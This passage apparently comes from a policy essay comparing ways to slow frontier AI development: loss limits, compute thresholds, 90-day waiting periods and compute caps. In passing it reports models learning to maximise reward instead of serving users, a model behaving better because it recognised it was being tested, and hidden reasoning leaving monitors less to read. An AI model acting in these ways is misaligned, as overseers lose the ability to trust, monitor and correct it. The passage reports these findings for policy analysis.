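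| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so readers cannot compare their losses. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

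Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be easy to evade. A developer could make its measured loss worse without weakening the finished product by changing how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or by training partly towards another goal. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To get a worse score on a capabilities index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, which an auditor is more likely to catch. Davidmanheim partly disagrees because he thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures unless a developer deliberately sabotages it.

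Kaplan's last concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intense training can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its users want. In an automated check of four models with the same later training, Anthropic found that those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

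The evidence comes from only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. In support of Pachocki's view, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the monitors can use stronger models too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, and a limit that covers both stages of training would depend less on the answer.

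Anthropic's alternative is to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capabilities index for finished models, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how far people remain involved. This combination would be harder to evade but also harder to turn into a clear rule, because companies would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

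Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Kaplan thinks better algorithms might let a developer stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run. Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. At the rate algorithms are improving, the lower threshold may also soon be outdated.

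### From measurement to delay

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let evaluators work inside the company and test models that only its staff use. This addresses the three-month gap between public and internal models, and lets someone outside management see any measure the companies adopt. However, the evaluators cannot stop a project, and METR's experience in the autumn showed that a company may withdraw part of an assessment before it is finished.

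In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more direct way to slow development. A company that finishes a much stronger model would test it for perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Kaplan supports a waiting period of this kind. Anthropic's charts show new internal models in August, September and November. If all three had been subject to a 90-day wait, the September model could not have helped with research until December, after its successor had arrived. The company would always have been working with an older model, which would have slowed the feedback from one generation to the next but not stopped it.

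The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". The September model scored 6 points more than the August one, a gain that took Anthropic about five months at its pace before late 2025. A company that wanted to avoid the wait could split such a gain between two releases, unless the rule counted the total gain since the last model that passed its tests.

Anthropic has begun by delaying its own next frontier model. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining by at least six weeks and work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. Stein-Perlman's objection to limits on individual models applies here, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. If methods became four times as efficient each year (an invented rate), a training run that started six weeks late would use methods about 17% more efficient. Stein-Perlman would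 prefer to cap the computing power companies use.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, work out what such a cap would have to cover. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, which would leave companies little room to relabel work. They prefer to exempt some work, so that companies can spend the remaining computing power on safety and on giving outsiders access to models. When a case is unclear, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt real capabilities research. Such a cap would slow the search for better algorithms, which limits on loss and waiting periods mostly don't affect. But it depends on checking how a company divides its computing power, a check that Anthropic dropped.

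Critics suspect that these proposals would protect the companies making them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The leading firms can most easily afford evaluators, safety documents and computing power for monitoring. They would also have the most influence over what is measured and where each limit is set, since only they have models near those limits. A smaller developer that reached them a year later might face rules that suited its rivals' methods.

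The limits would at first slow only the leading companies. If a company is eight months ahead and stops for three, competitors who keep working can reduce its lead to five. Pachocki also accepted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer view of its position. The accusation is stronger against a rule that imposes the same fixed costs on every developer, however weak its models, than against one that applies only to models above a stated level of ability.
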